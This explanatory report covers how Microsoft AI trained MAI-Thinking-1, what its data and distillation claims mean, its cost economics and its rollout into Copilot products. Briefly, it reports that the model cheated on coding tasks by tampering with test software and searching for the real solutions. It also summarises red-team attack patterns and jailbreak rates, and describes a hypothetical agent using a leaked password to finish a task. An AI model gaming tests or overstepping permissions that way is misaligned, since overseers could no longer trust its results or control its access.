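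Without intervention, a model trained this way tends either to settle on one way of answering and stop exploring or to produce increasingly random output. GRPO sets a limit beyond which raising a token's probability brings an update no further benefit. Microsoft AI made that limit adjustable. The software raised it from 2.5 times the old probability towards 5 times when the model's output became too uniform, which let the probability of unlikely tokens rise faster, and lowered it again when the output became too varied.

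The lab also rewarded reasoning in English, because mixed languages tended to precede breakdowns in training. It penalized length most strongly on easy problems, which discouraged the model from thinking about them at length. The maximum length of an attempt started at 8,000 tokens and doubled in steps to 128,000.

### Three specialists

The lab trained three separate copies of the base model, so that teams could work in parallel.

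The first specialised in science, mathematics and competitive programming. It was trained on more than 5 million problems from textbooks, academic PDFs, forums, competitions and commercial suppliers, all with answers that software or another model could check. Answer keys contain mistakes, so the lab looked for problems where its strongest solver usually disagreed with the key. It then gave both answers, unlabelled, to a judge and dropped the problem if the judge preferred the solver's.

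The second specialised in agentic coding and tool use. Microsoft AI built its training tasks from public GitHub pull requests, which are proposed changes to a software project. For each one, it restored the project to its state before the change, gave the model a description of the problem, and checked the result with the project's own tests. Some tests had to go from failing to passing, and the others had to keep passing. Of the 102 million pull requests the lab started with, about 4.87 million were suitable in principle, and 265,617 became working tasks with reliable tests.

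The model found ways to cheat, such as searching the project's history for the real solution and interfering with the software that ran the tests. If it had internet access, it could also look up the original pull request. The lab deleted later project history, restricted internet access, restored the test files before grading and used other models to detect suspicious behaviour. It concedes that some kinds of tampering are still hard to prevent.

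Microsoft AI's launch-day model card attributes the model's programming ability to training in more than 8 million reinforcement learning environments. The technical report doesn't explain this number. It lists the 265,617 coding tasks, 160,000 programming problems, about 130,000 tasks with other tools, and more than 5 million science and mathematics problems, for a total closer to 6 million. The rest may be artificial coding tasks, whose number the report doesn't give, but most of the 8 million were probably not realistic software projects.

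Microsoft trained the third specialist to be helpful and safe. Since no test can check whether advice is useful, the rewards came largely from a model trained on human preferences and from AI judges using written criteria.

### Merging the specialists

The lab merged the specialists by self-distillation. It collected successful answers, including the reasoning, from all three and trained a new copy of the base model to reproduce them. Of these examples, 56 per cent came from science, mathematics and programming, 11 per cent from agentic work and 33 per cent from helpfulness and safety. A final, lighter round of reinforcement learning improved safety and style and reduced needless refusals.

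Microsoft AI had already relied on self-distillation throughout the project. Small numerical errors sometimes built up until a training run collapsed, and restarting from an earlier copy of the model often failed because that copy was already damaged. The lab instead trained a fresh copy on the best answers from the failed run and continued from there. About a million examples were enough to recover the old performance.

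The same technique passed on what one base model had learned to the next, which probably explains the short schedule. According to Microsoft, the lab first used the model's training data in March 2026, less than three months before Build, and pre-training took three weeks of that time. The lab could hardly have fitted thousands of steps of reinforcement learning into the rest if each new base model had to learn to reason again. The series of models was therefore trained "from scratch", but the last base model learned much of its reasoning from its predecessors.

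### A reward for safety and against refusal

Microsoft AI says it trained the model with a reward that penalized both helping with dangerous requests and refusing harmless ones. One judge checked whether an answer broke the safety policy. Another compared the answer with the expected response to that prompt, which could be a refusal, a partial refusal or full help, and reduced the reward if the model refused too much or helped with a severely harmful request.

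An answer that broke the policy got the lowest possible reward, however well written it was, while a needless refusal only lowered the score. An audit supported this design, as the lab's model of human preferences gave at least 3 out of 5 to 87.8 per cent of the answers that broke the policy. If the lab had averaged the scores, good writing could have made up for dangerous content.

On Microsoft's own prompts, MAI-Thinking-1 struck a better balance than Claude Sonnet 4.6 in five of eight harm categories. The largest gains were on weapons of mass destruction, self-harm, and elections and politics.

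The lab also paid people to attack the model, a practice called red-teaming. In 15 rounds during development, testers tried more than 2,170 scenarios over five to ten turns of conversation each. Successful attacks often began with a harmless pretext and escalated, presented the request as fiction, or claimed a professional qualification. The lab turned these patterns into training examples. From before these fixes to the final version, successful attacks in the priority categories fell by about 22 per cent overall:

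| Category | Fall in successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | about 44% |
| Hate and fairness | about 43% |
| Child safety | about 30% |
| Mental health | about 20% |

These are relative changes, and the report doesn't give the rates behind them. A fall of 22 per cent could be from 50 successes in 100 attempts to 39, or from 5 to about 4. The separate jailbreak tests, in which adaptive attacks worked 26.8 per cent of the time, are better evidence of how well the finished model resists attack. The internal red team worked mostly in English and did not test the model with tools. That is a serious gap because Microsoft sells the model for agentic coding, and a model that can run commands can carry out a harmful request as well as describe how to do it.

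### How clean is the data?

Microsoft promoted the training data as much as the model. Its launch-day announcement described "enterprise grade, clean and commercially licensed data", a phrase Willison (2026) quoted in a blog entry written at the conference. He wondered whether these might be the first generally useful coding models trained without an unlicensed copy of the web, but after reading the technical report he added that they were not.

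The report describes a mixture of "publicly available and licensed" material. The public part includes Microsoft's own crawl and the 24.2 billion pages left after filtering Common Crawl, a free archive of the web. Most of the code came from public GitHub projects. Books and journals, which the lab acquired through agreements with publishers and other providers, supplied only 3.1 per cent of the tokens. The report doesn't specify how much of the remainder Microsoft paid for. The DeepLearning.AI article *Microsoft Strikes Out on Its Own* says that the lab trained primarily on licensed material, which the report doesn't support. In its EU disclosure, Microsoft said that the data included material protected by copyright, trademark or patent.

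Six days after the launch, Suleyman's post about the seven models had changed:

| Subject | Suleyman, 2 June | Suleyman, 8 June |
|---|---|---|
| How Microsoft made all seven models | "with zero distillation" | With "clean, enterprise grade data lineage" |
| Training from scratch | "We train from scratch" | "We train our reasoning models from scratch" |
| Other labs' models | "We don't distill from other labs" | The same, now stated twice |
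| Licences | "clean and appropriately licensed" | The same in one paragraph; "clean, traceable, and enterprise-grade" in another |

The update has a date but no explanation. Its new paragraph rules out only "opaque" data, while an older paragraph still says that Microsoft doesn't rely on "unlicensed or opaque data". Someone seems to have corrected one passage and missed the other. By 12 August, the page about MAI-Thinking-1 used only the "traceable" wording.

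The new wording is easier to defend. Microsoft's crawler obeys robots.txt, a file in which a website can tell crawlers to stay away, and the lab excluded paywalled pages and known piracy sites. The Decoder's *Microsoft trained its MAI models on unlicensed web data* objects that this leaves website owners to protect themselves, as if an unlocked door were an invitation. Blocking the crawler can also be costly for them. Microsoft collected the pages with Bingbot, which gathers material for its search engine too, so a site that shuts it out completely may disappear from Bing. (Bing does respect finer controls within a page.)

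Calling the training data "clean" is fair if the word means carefully filtered, and Microsoft AI documents its filters in unusual detail. But the launch announcement used "clean" to mean licensed, which is misleading. Business customers might reasonably expect licensed data to reduce the risk of copyright claims. "Traceable" is also only partly accurate, because Microsoft keeps the full list of datasets and suppliers secret, so customers can't trace where the text came from even if the lab can.

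### Did Microsoft avoid distillation?

The claim that MAI-Thinking-1 had no outside teacher model is better supported. The original claim of "zero distillation" was wrong if taken literally, since Microsoft distilled three specialist models into one, but all three were its own. Microsoft states that the model-generated text it directly trained MAI-Thinking-1 on came only from internal models, including versions of MAI-Base-1.

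Other companies' technology played a smaller part in the training. The model uses OpenAI's tokenizer, o200k_base, which divides text into tokens from a list of 200,019. Microsoft AI got slightly better results with its own tokenizers but chose OpenAI's because the lab's tools already worked with it. OpenAI has published this tokenizer, and using it does not transfer any of the abilities of OpenAI's models. A small model from Alibaba's Qwen family helped find near-duplicate documents, and a larger one graded web pages about code. The Qwen models influenced which text the lab kept but wrote none of it. Their use contradicts Suleyman's statement that Microsoft built "every component of the system" itself, as does the lab's use of published methods from Google, Nvidia and DeepSeek.

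Consumer Copilot logs were a more sensitive source because their answers had come largely from OpenAI's models. Training MAI-Thinking-1 to imitate those answers would have indirectly distilled OpenAI's models. Microsoft used logs from people who had not opted out, but says it used them only as prompts and context and had its own models write the answers.

Microsoft probably could not avoid training MAI-Thinking-1 on some output from OpenAI's models. The GitHub data runs to June 2025, when programmers had been using GitHub Copilot and similar assistants for years, so OpenAI's models must have written some of the public code. The report describes a detector for AI-written web pages but no equivalent for code, the largest part of the training text. Training on this code incidentally is still very different from deliberately copying a stronger model's reasoning.

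Microsoft had previously used other companies' models to develop its own. According to *Microsoft Strikes Out on Its Own*, Microsoft's small Phi models were trained using OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5, and the earlier MAI-DS-R1 was an adapted version of DeepSeek's R1.

Microsoft AI now argues that capabilities should be "learned, not inherited". It says that a model trained to imitate another, a method called distillation, takes on its teacher's design choices, adapts poorly to new situations and is harder to steer. The lab also believes such a model is harder to improve through long reinforcement learning. The case for distillation is mainly practical. Bouchard, a co-founder of the training company Towards AI, points out that a strong model can generate a million more examples cheaply and quickly, while finding and checking good human data is slow and expensive. Microsoft also had the means to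 distil OpenAI's models, since its licence gave it the finished models until 2032, although using them for AGI research could make the computing thresholds in the October agreement apply.

The lab's technical argument is plausible but largely untested. Its researchers found that training a model on too many examples from their own earlier runs narrowed its answers and left less room for later improvement, but the report has no experiment with another company's model as the teacher. A fair test would train one copy of MAI-Base-1 on such a model's reasoning, let a second copy learn by trial and error, and then give both the same further reinforcement learning.

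Independence is a stronger argument for Microsoft training its own teacher models. A lab that uses a competitor's model as its teacher needs continued access to it and must wait for the competitor to improve it. Microsoft accepted slower early progress in return for a process it could continue without OpenAI.

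## Microsoft's case for training its own models: cost and control

When reporters visited Microsoft's Silicon Valley campus around the time of Build, Sophie Lebrecht said the company needed to be "self-sustaining" and avoid "taking huge dependencies" because AI was changing so fast, according to The Star's *Microsoft unveils AI models in push for independence from OpenAI* (2026). In court a few weeks earlier, Nadella had described Microsoft's "massive dependency" on OpenAI.

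Lebrecht had joined Microsoft's AI team in March 2026 from Ai2, where she was chief operating officer under Farhadi. They had earlier worked together at Xnor.ai, Farhadi's start-up, which Apple bought in early 2020. According to Runtime's *AI2's Sophie Lebrecht*, she ran Xnor.ai's strategy and operations and had previously co-founded Neon Labs. At Ai2 she argued for open models because researchers know surprisingly little about how language models work and need to be able to examine them. Microsoft has not opened its own leading models. Farhadi told GeekWire in August that he was still "a big advocate of open source", but Microsoft seemed to have no near-term plans to open them.

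Lebrecht's comment explains why Microsoft might want independence from OpenAI, but not what it would gain. Suleyman, Nadella and Farhadi argue that Microsoft's own models cost less to run and give Microsoft and its customers more control.

### Every answer costs money

Selling one more copy of Word costs Microsoft almost nothing, but every Copilot answer uses computing power. In a blog post on 23 July, Nadella wrote that software now had "real marginal cost for the first time", according to ITPro's *‘We are now seeing MAI models outperform general-purpose frontier models’*. He proposed choosing the cheapest model that does each task well enough and improving the instructions and tools around it.

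Suleyman was blunter about Anthropic. He said in June that Microsoft pays it "a lot of money" and that he wants to "reduce and ultimately eliminate that cost". The Next Web's *Microsoft’s AI chief says the company wants to “eliminate” what it pays* pointed out that customers were struggling with costs too. Uber used up its 2026 AI coding budget in four months, then limited each employee to $1,500 a month per tool.

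Constellation Research's *Why Microsoft AI's approach is right time, right place* argued that these worries made Microsoft's timing good, even though the company was "playing catch-up" in models. Farhadi likewise expects AI companies to compete on cost, reliability and specialisation more than on benchmark scores. He called it "a no-brainer" to use a model that does the same work as well or better for much less money, though this reasoning holds only if the cheaper model does match the quality.

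### How Frontier Tuning works

Microsoft's main method for making a cheap model good enough is Frontier Tuning, its service for adapting an MAI model to one company's work. It applies the kind of reinforcement learning that produced MAI-Thinking-1 to the customer's own tasks.

Suppose an insurer wants a model to assess claims. It would first build a reinforcement learning environment with past claims, a copy of its staff's software, and a way to score each attempt. The score might depend on whether the model reached the same decision as an experienced assessor and cited the right clause of the policy. After training, the insurer would have a version of the model that has learned its procedures.

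Such a model can be cheaper to run because it needs to be good at only one kind of work, so it can be smaller. It may also need fewer tokens, since the insurer no longer has to explain its rules in every prompt. But the insurer must first build the environment and pay for the training, so tuning makes sense only for tasks that staff repeat often enough to recover those costs.

Scoring is the difficult part. If past assessors made consistent mistakes, the model will learn them. Spreadsheet work is fairly easy to check because a formula either gives the right total or it doesn't, but a consultant's advice is much harder to score.

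### The tenfold savings

At Build, Suleyman gave two examples of what tuning could save. He said a model Microsoft had tuned for Excel did about as well as GPT-5.4 in tests and was "up to 10X more efficient". He also said that on tasks from the consulting firm McKinsey, a tuned MAI model beat GPT-5.5 on quality at a tenth of the cost.

The Excel figure is a projection, not a measure of what Microsoft actually spends to run Excel's AI features. According to a footnote in Microsoft AI's keynote transcript, Microsoft expects the tuned model to produce ten times as many output tokens per dollar as GPT-5.5, and up to about ten times as many as GPT-5.4. It based this estimate on OpenAI's public prices and its own prices for MAI models, adjusted for the cost of running models of different sizes.

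It also measures cost per token, but customers care about cost per finished task. The saving would be fivefold if the tuned model wrote twice as many tokens as GPT-5.4 to fix the same spreadsheet, and twentyfold if it wrote half as many. The footnote doesn't cover input tokens either, and a model that works on large spreadsheets may read far more than it writes.

The McKinsey claim has no footnote. Suleyman did not say how many tasks were tested, who judged the answers, or what the win rate was. He also seems to have compared a tuned model with an untuned one. That comparison is reasonable for a customer deciding whether to pay for tuning, but it doesn't show that Microsoft needed to train the underlying model itself, because its licence lets it fine-tune OpenAI's models too. A fairer test would give a small OpenAI model the same training on the same McKinsey tasks.

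Nadella's claim in July that MAI models outperform general-purpose models "in many use-cases" has the same weakness. The savings Microsoft later reported from live products are better evidence about cost, but they don't show whether a tuned OpenAI model would have saved as much.

### What Maia 200 adds

Microsoft also hopes to save money by running its models on Maia 200, a chip of its own design, instead of buying every chip from Nvidia. At Build, Suleyman cited a 30 per cent improvement that Nadella had just mentioned, and a "further" gain of 1.4 times in performance per watt when MAI models ran on the chip.

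The transcript gives no baseline for the 30 per cent figure. It probably comes from Microsoft's January 2026 announcement of the chip, in which the company claimed 30 per cent better performance per dollar than the newest hardware it was then using. If so, one gain is relative to money and the other to electricity, so multiplying them to get a total of 1.82 isn't valid.

The baseline for the 1.4 figure is also unclear. Suleyman mentioned it just after saying Microsoft was testing MAI-Thinking-1 on Maia 200 against Nvidia's GB200, so the GB200 may be the baseline. But in his launch post he credited the gain to designing the models and the chip together, which could mean the baseline is Maia 200 before that work. He repeated the figure on 29 July as "40% better performance per watt", again without giving a baseline.

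Even with the GB200 as the baseline, the direct saving on electricity would be small. A chip that does 1.4 times as much work per watt needs 29 per cent less electricity for the same work. A rack of 72 Nvidia processors of this generation draws roughly 120 kilowatts, or 1.7 kilowatts per processor. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, each processor uses about 13 cents of electricity an hour. The more efficient chip would save about 4 cents of that, compared with a rental price of several dollars an hour.

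The gain is worth much more where Microsoft can't get a larger grid connection for a data centre, because chips that do 1.4 times as much per watt let the same site serve 40 per cent more requests. Suleyman seems to have had this in mind when he told the audience that "every watt counts at this scale".

When Microsoft designs its own models, it can choose layers and experts that suit its Maia 200 chip. Its licence would also let it adapt OpenAI's models to the chip, but those designs are already fixed when Microsoft receives them.

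### What the pre-training run cost

Microsoft has to weigh these savings against the cost of making the models. Its technical report gives enough detail for a rough estimate of one part of that cost, the pre-training of MAI-Thinking-1. Including lost time, the run took about 510 hours on 8,192 chips, or about 4.2 million chip-hours.

At an assumed rate of $4 per chip-hour, the run would have cost about $17 million. Microsoft has not published its chip costs. At $3 the total would be $12.5 million, and at $8 it would be $33 million.

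This leaves out most of what Microsoft spent:

- Mid-training, which would add a little under $2 million at the same speed and hourly rate.
- Reinforcement learning. The largest job used 4,864 newer chips, which would cost about $3.3 million a week at $4 an hour. The total would depend on how many weeks such jobs ran.
- Experiments and failures. The two large models that Microsoft AI trained to compare mixtures of training text would have cost roughly $14 million together.
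- Researchers' salaries, licensed data, human raters, and the reported $650 million for the rights to Inflection's intellectual property. That payment alone is almost 40 times the estimated cost of the pre-training run.

Microsoft, with annual revenue of about $282 billion, can easily afford a $17 million training run. The larger expense is maintaining a lab that can repeat such a run every few months.

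### How much use would pay for the lab?

If an in-house model costs *F* dollars to make and saves *s* dollars on every million tokens, Microsoft breaks even after *F* ÷ *s* million tokens.

Suppose, with invented prices, an outside model costs customers $10 per million output tokens and an MAI model does the same work for $1. Suppose also that both prices include a gross margin of 66 per cent, like Microsoft's cloud business as a whole. Running the models then costs $3.40 and $0.34 per million tokens. Finally, suppose the whole lab costs $1 billion a year.

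How much Microsoft saves depends on which model it replaces:

| Model replaced | Microsoft's cost per million tokens | Saving with MAI | Tokens needed to recover $17 million | Tokens needed each year to recover $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An outside model bought at list price | $10.00 | $9.66 | 1.8 trillion | 104 trillion |
| An OpenAI model run under the licence | $3.40 | $3.06 | 5.6 trillion | 327 trillion |
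| A smaller OpenAI model that costs a fifth as much to run | $0.68 | $0.34 | 50 trillion | 2,900 trillion |

The table supports one objection to the tenfold claim, that Microsoft doesn't pay OpenAI's public prices. When Microsoft uses an OpenAI model in Excel, it pays only for computing, with no licence fee or revenue share. The saving in this example is therefore $3.06 per million tokens, not the $9 calculated from list prices.

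The objection affects the dollars saved more than the ratio. Both prices Microsoft compared probably include a profit margin. If the margins are similar, the MAI model is still ten times cheaper to run. If Microsoft priced its own model close to cost, so that running it costs $1, it is 3.4 times cheaper than the OpenAI model.

Microsoft 365 Copilot had 15 million paying users in March 2026. Divided among them, 327 trillion tokens a year would come to about 87,000 tokens, or some 65,000 words, per user per working day. Nobody reads that much from a chatbot, but an agent that reasons at length and works for hours can generate it, so the lab's finances may depend on whether customers adopt agents widely.

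The example probably overstates how much MAI-Thinking-1 would save. Suleyman's tenfold figures apply to tuned models, and the Excel model he described in July was based on the much smaller MAI-Code-1-Flash. MAI-Thinking-1 uses seven times as many active parameters per token, so it would save less.

On the other hand, the example may understate the value of saved computing, because Microsoft has been short of chips. If a smaller model frees a chip that Microsoft can rent to an Azure customer, Microsoft gains the whole rental price, which is well above the cost of running the chip.

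Cost is a much stronger reason for Microsoft to replace Anthropic's models than OpenAI's. Microsoft's licence doesn't cover Anthropic's models, so every request it moves from Claude to an MAI model saves a payment to another company, though Microsoft presumably gets a discount on the list price, which would reduce the saving. The difference helps explain why Suleyman named Anthropic and not OpenAI when he talked about eliminating a cost, even though OpenAI supplied far more of Microsoft's AI.

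Lower costs may not help customers, since Microsoft can keep the savings as profit. Windows Central's *Microsoft launches seven in‑house AI models to cut developer costs* predicted that owning both the model and the cloud would let Microsoft charge developers less. Microsoft did price MAI-Code-1-Flash below Claude Haiku 4.5 in GitHub Copilot. It emphasized cost again in the autumn, when it announced its next group of models in Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026).

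### Could a model disappear?

Microsoft's second argument is about control, starting with the supply of models. Suleyman (2026) wrote in *Optimizing the frontier performance curve* that every business must assume any model it relies on "could disappear" because of a security incident, a disagreement over business or policy, or a geopolitical shift. Every model in a product should therefore be replaceable.

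Replacing an agent's model takes more than changing a setting, because the agent also depends on its harness, the data it can use, its memory of earlier work, and the actions it may take. If a company builds these parts around one family of models, a new model may misuse the tools or misread the stored notes. Suleyman advises building them so that they don't depend on any one family.

This is good advice, but it doesn't show that a company needs to train its own models. A business with a flexible harness and contracts with three suppliers can also survive losing one. Training its own model gives Microsoft a fallback that no supplier can withdraw, raise the price of, or offer to a competitor first. GeekWire described the MAI models as alternatives to those of partners and rivals "with competing allegiances", a phrase that fits OpenAI now that it has a deal with Amazon.

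Microsoft already has much of this protection for OpenAI's models. Its licence gives it the weights until 2032, so it could keep running the models it has even if OpenAI closed. It has no such rights to Claude. For both supply and cost, MAI's models therefore protect Microsoft more against Anthropic than against OpenAI now, and will protect it against OpenAI mainly after 2032.

A fallback model must also be able to handle the tasks it takes over. In July, Microsoft AI released MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, a security model designed to handle up to 90 per cent of the tasks in Microsoft's MDASH security system. MDASH sends the hardest 10 per cent to GPT-5.4. If GPT-5.4 became unavailable, Microsoft would need another strong model for those tasks, where failure is most likely.

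### Where the training data came from

Suleyman also wants control over what goes into a model. He told Semafor that when you distil another company's model, you have "stuffed your model full of somebody else's knowledge". If the original model was trained on pirated books, or has an odd bias, the lab that copies it may never find out. A lab that collects its own training text can trace a problem to its source and leave that source out of the next model.

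Microsoft has gained this control, but its customers mostly have not, because they can't see the full list of sources. Not all of the training text was licensed, so The Stack went too far when it wrote that the models carried "no exposure" to copyright settlements of the kind that cost Anthropic more than a billion dollars. Training its own models may even increase Microsoft's legal risk, because it makes Microsoft, rather than OpenAI, responsible for choices about training data.

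### Who controls a tuned model

In mid-July Nadella argued that companies give AI suppliers their know-how as well as their money. A supplier that sees how thousands of firms use its model can improve the model, or build a product that competes with them. He called this the "reverse information paradox". Farhadi similarly told GeekWire that companies used to think of their data as their intellectual property, but "IP is also how you work".

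Microsoft proposes to solve this with Frontier Tuning. The insurer's procedures would go into a private version of the model, and Microsoft would not use them to improve the version it sells to others. "Only you control the resulting model," Suleyman told developers at Build. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, is developing a health model with Microsoft and will own it outright.

Nadella's worry is reasonable, but he overstates the difference between Microsoft and its competitors. OpenAI and Anthropic have long told business customers that, by default, they don't train models on customer data. ITPro found his criticism "peculiar" because Microsoft sells both companies' models throughout its products. Microsoft's advantage would have to come from the tuned weights, which hold far more of a company's know-how than a prompt does.

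Suleyman promised ordinary customers control of their tuned models, but he did not say whether they could take the weights to Amazon's cloud or keep using them after leaving Microsoft, as an owner presumably could. If they can't, Frontier Tuning conflicts with his advice that every model should be replaceable, because the more an insurer's work depends on a tuned MAI model, the harder it becomes to switch. The insurer's best protection would be to keep its test cases and scoring rules in a form it could use to train another company's model.

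Berry (2026) concludes in *Microsoft's AI Strategy* that Microsoft cares more about controlling the platform on which companies run AI than about short-term returns. Frontier Tuning fits this conclusion, since Microsoft could lose money on MAI models for years and still gain if tuning them keeps customers on Azure.

### A code of conduct for MAI's models

A company that trains a model also decides how it should behave. Microsoft can add instructions and filters to Claude, but Anthropic decides what Claude learns to refuse and how it handles conflicting instructions. Microsoft makes those decisions for MAI's models.

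In September 2026, Microsoft AI published draft rules for its models in *Humanist AI in practice* (2026) and asked for comments. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above a model's capability, autonomy and task completion. A model must accept being shut down, and it must fail a task rather than work around the rules to finish it.

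The ranking matters most for agents. Suppose a coding agent has to repair a program by morning but lacks permission to open a file it needs. In an old log, it finds a password that would give it access. A model trained only to finish tasks may well use the password. Under the draft, the agent should stop and report that it could not complete the repair.

Reinforcement learning can easily teach a model to break rules in order to succeed, as it did when MAI-Thinking-1 learned to cheat on its coding tasks. To follow the draft, Microsoft would have to score an honest failure higher than a success that broke the rules. The lab already did something similar for safety by giving the lowest possible reward to any answer that broke its policy. Broken rules are harder to catch in a long agent task because the judge has to examine hundreds of actions instead of one answer.

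Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training when it was published, and a revised version is meant to guide development from 2027, so the draft did not shape the models launched at Build. It is more specific than Suleyman's 2025 essay on humanist superintelligence, which set no clear limit on autonomy. But only tests of models trained on it can show whether they behave as Microsoft wants.

### The case against

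The simplest objection is that Microsoft is paying twice, because it already has OpenAI's finished models and now also pays for a lab to make its own. Goldman and Kahn (2025) noted in Fortune that self-sufficiency required "significant investments" in chips for Suleyman's team, while Microsoft went on working closely with OpenAI. Axios called the race Microsoft was joining "expensive and crowded". Microsoft also can't rent customers the chips it uses to train MAI models.

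The models are also weaker. The Star put MAI-Thinking-1's launch about a year and a half after the first reasoning models from OpenAI and Google. It was less far behind in quality, since it roughly matched DeepSeek V3.2, which was then six months old.

A small difference in quality can outweigh a large difference in price. Suppose one model costs 10 cents per task and succeeds 90 per cent of the time, while another costs 1 cent and succeeds 80 per cent of the time. If an employee has to spend $5 worth of time fixing each failure, the first model costs an average of 60 cents per task and the second costs $1.01, about two thirds more.

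Microsoft's approach is to give a small model only the tasks it does well and send the rest to a stronger one, as in MDASH. This works if the system can predict which tasks are hard. Microsoft still needs the stronger model, which so far has usually come from OpenAI or Anthropic.

Critics could also argue that Microsoft should buy from more suppliers instead. It already sells models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others through Foundry, and competition between them keeps prices down. Open-weight models would be an even cheaper fallback, and no developer can take back weights that Microsoft has downloaded. Microsoft could tune a strong open-weight model, such as Kimi K2.6, for Excel without paying to train one from scratch.

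Suleyman's partial reply, according to Semafor, is that companies that turn to Chinese open-weight models such as DeepSeek's are making a mistake, because labs that rely on distillation take a shortcut that often leads to a dead end. Some of Microsoft's customers might also refuse a Chinese model for security reasons, however well it performed. Open weights would let Microsoft keep using a model it already had, but if the Chinese labs stopped publishing new ones, Microsoft would need its own researchers to make further progress.

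For the next few years, buying models from several suppliers looks like a cheaper way for Microsoft to protect itself against losing any one of them than training its own. Its own lab is easier to justify as preparation for 2033, when the OpenAI licence will have ended and Microsoft will need either a new agreement or a competitive model of its own. A team that can train such a model takes years to build, so Microsoft could not wait until 2032 to start. The lab also helps Microsoft negotiate before then, because OpenAI and Anthropic can't charge it much more than it would cost to do without them. This only requires MAI's models to be good enough that Microsoft could credibly switch to them.

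## The models enter Microsoft's products, July to September 2026

Microsoft first ended its reliance on OpenAI in its Office programs by paying another outside lab. In the summer of 2025, customers complained that Copilot was buggy and poor at automating work in Excel and PowerPoint. Charles Lamanna, who led Microsoft's business applications and agents, proposed to Nadella that Microsoft buy access to Anthropic's models.

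Lamanna later told The Information that this was "heresy" at the time, in an interview that Parekh (2026) retells in *AI*. Microsoft could use OpenAI's models at no extra cost, and Judson Althoff, its commercial chief, objected to Anthropic's price. Lamanna persuaded Nadella with demonstrations in which Claude did better at mathematics in Excel and made better-looking slides. He also thought that too long a period of "model monogamy" was "dangerous" because Copilot would come to depend on one model's behaviour.

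*Expanding model choice in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Lamanna, 2025) announced on 24 September 2025 that customers could use Claude in Researcher and in Copilot Studio, a tool for building agents. A company's administrator had to switch Claude on, because Anthropic's models ran outside Microsoft's environment and under Anthropic's terms. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Will Use Anthropic Models in Office 365 Copilot* reports that the models ran on Amazon's cloud and that GitHub Copilot already used Anthropic's models for some agent features.

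Microsoft turned Claude on by default for most business customers on 7 January 2026. Customers in the EU, the EFTA countries and the UK still had to opt in, according to the notice to administrators reproduced in PUPUWEB's *Anthropic models will be available by default in Copilot experiences* (2025). The Copilot licence included Claude at no extra charge (Directions on Microsoft, 2026), so Microsoft had to cover the cost.

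### How Copilot chooses a model

At first, the model Copilot used depended on the type of task. Lamanna said in March 2026 that Copilot Cowork, an agent for multi-step office work, sent long-running tasks to Claude, while ordinary chat went to OpenAI's models (TBPN Digest, *Microsoft launches Copilot Cowork*, 2026).

A fixed rule like this is easy to build but can be wasteful, because a task's length doesn't always match its difficulty. Lamanna's teams therefore built a router, which uses one of Microsoft's own language models to pick the cheapest model that can do each job well enough. Users get the router when they leave Copilot in "auto" mode. Nadella told investors in October that 90 per cent of Copilot queries used it, according to CRN's *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (2026).

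OpenAI's models are often the cheapest for Microsoft to use, because Microsoft's licence spares it the kind of fee it pays Anthropic. In 2026, as OpenAI's models caught up with Anthropic's, Lamanna had Copilot use OpenAI's more for "agent mode", in which a model reasons for longer about a task in Office. Even so, Parekh writes that Microsoft was on track to pay Anthropic more than $2 billion a year for Copilot. That is about $67 a year for each of Copilot's 30 million paid seats.

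The router makes every supplier easier to replace, but it doesn't necessarily reduce Microsoft's dependence on OpenAI. In agent mode it increased that dependence, because work moved from Anthropic to OpenAI.

### Tens of thousands of prompts

On 7 July 2026 Bloomberg reported, citing one person familiar with Microsoft's AI strategy, that Microsoft had begun to replace OpenAI's and Anthropic's models with MAI models in some features of its apps. *Microsoft is reportedly ditching OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that MAI models were handling "tens of thousands of prompts" in programs such as Excel and Outlook, while Copilot processed many millions a week. Wheatley gives no period for the smaller number, but Channel Insider's *Microsoft Shifts More AI Workloads to In-House MAI Models* (2026) gives it as a weekly figure.

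If MAI answered 50,000 prompts out of 10 million, its share was 0.5%. The true share was probably lower, because Copilot had more than 30 million paid seats by late July. At only two prompts per seat each week, the total would be 60 million and MAI's share would be less than 0.1%. "Ditching" was therefore an inaccurate description of what Microsoft had done so far.

*Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps* (Stan, 2026) reports that Microsoft chose MAI models where cost or data residency favoured them. Data residency is a requirement to keep data in a particular country or region. It probably gave MAI a bigger advantage over Claude than over OpenAI's models, because Microsoft runs OpenAI's models in its own data centres, while Claude had started on Amazon's cloud and was still off by default in Europe.

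Microsoft's later figures don't show MAI's share of Copilot. Nadella's prepared remarks to investors on 29 July covered savings and quality but not the number of prompts. The 90 per cent figure he gave in October covers every request that passes through the router, including those it sends to OpenAI or Anthropic. MAI's share in Office probably rose after Bloomberg's report, because Microsoft announced its Excel model later in July.

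### Results from live products

In late July, Microsoft published results from products already using MAI models. Most of these results come from Microsoft AI's post *Hill-climbing MAI models for GitHub Copilot and Excel* and Suleyman's 29 July essay on performance and cost.

| Product | MAI model | Reported result | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excel | MAI-Code-1-Flash, trained further | Equal quality on the most common tasks, at a lower but unstated cost | GPT-5.6 |
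| GitHub Copilot in VS Code | MAI-Code-1-Flash | Developers accept its code about 10 per cent more often; median token use is 10 per cent lower | GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| PowerPoint | MAI-Image-2.5-Flash | Up to 84 per cent lower GPU costs | OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 |
| OneDrive | MAI-Image-2.5-Flash | Save rate up 26 per cent; up to 2.5 times the token efficiency | Not named |
| Dynamics 365 Contact Center | MAI-Voice-2-Flash | Up to 89 per cent lower GPU costs | Not named |
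| Dragon Copilot, for doctors | MAI-Transcribe-1.5 | Half the error rate in transcription and in identifying languages | Not named |

Microsoft published no sample sizes or margins of error for any of these results. The text model in the listed products was MAI-Code-1-Flash, not the much larger flagship, MAI-Thinking-1.

### From code to spreadsheets

Microsoft AI built the Excel model from a checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights) of MAI-Code-1-Flash, which had already learned to work inside GitHub Copilot's harness. The lab then trained it in a reinforcement learning environment for Excel to use the program's tools and do typical spreadsheet work.

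A coding agent reads files, decides what to change, edits them and checks the result. A spreadsheet agent does the same with cells and formulas, so a model that can already plan a series of tool calls mainly needs to learn new tools. Microsoft AI gives no details of the Excel tasks or how it scored them. It also has not published test results for the checkpoint from before and after the extra training, so it's unclear how much of the skill carried over from coding.

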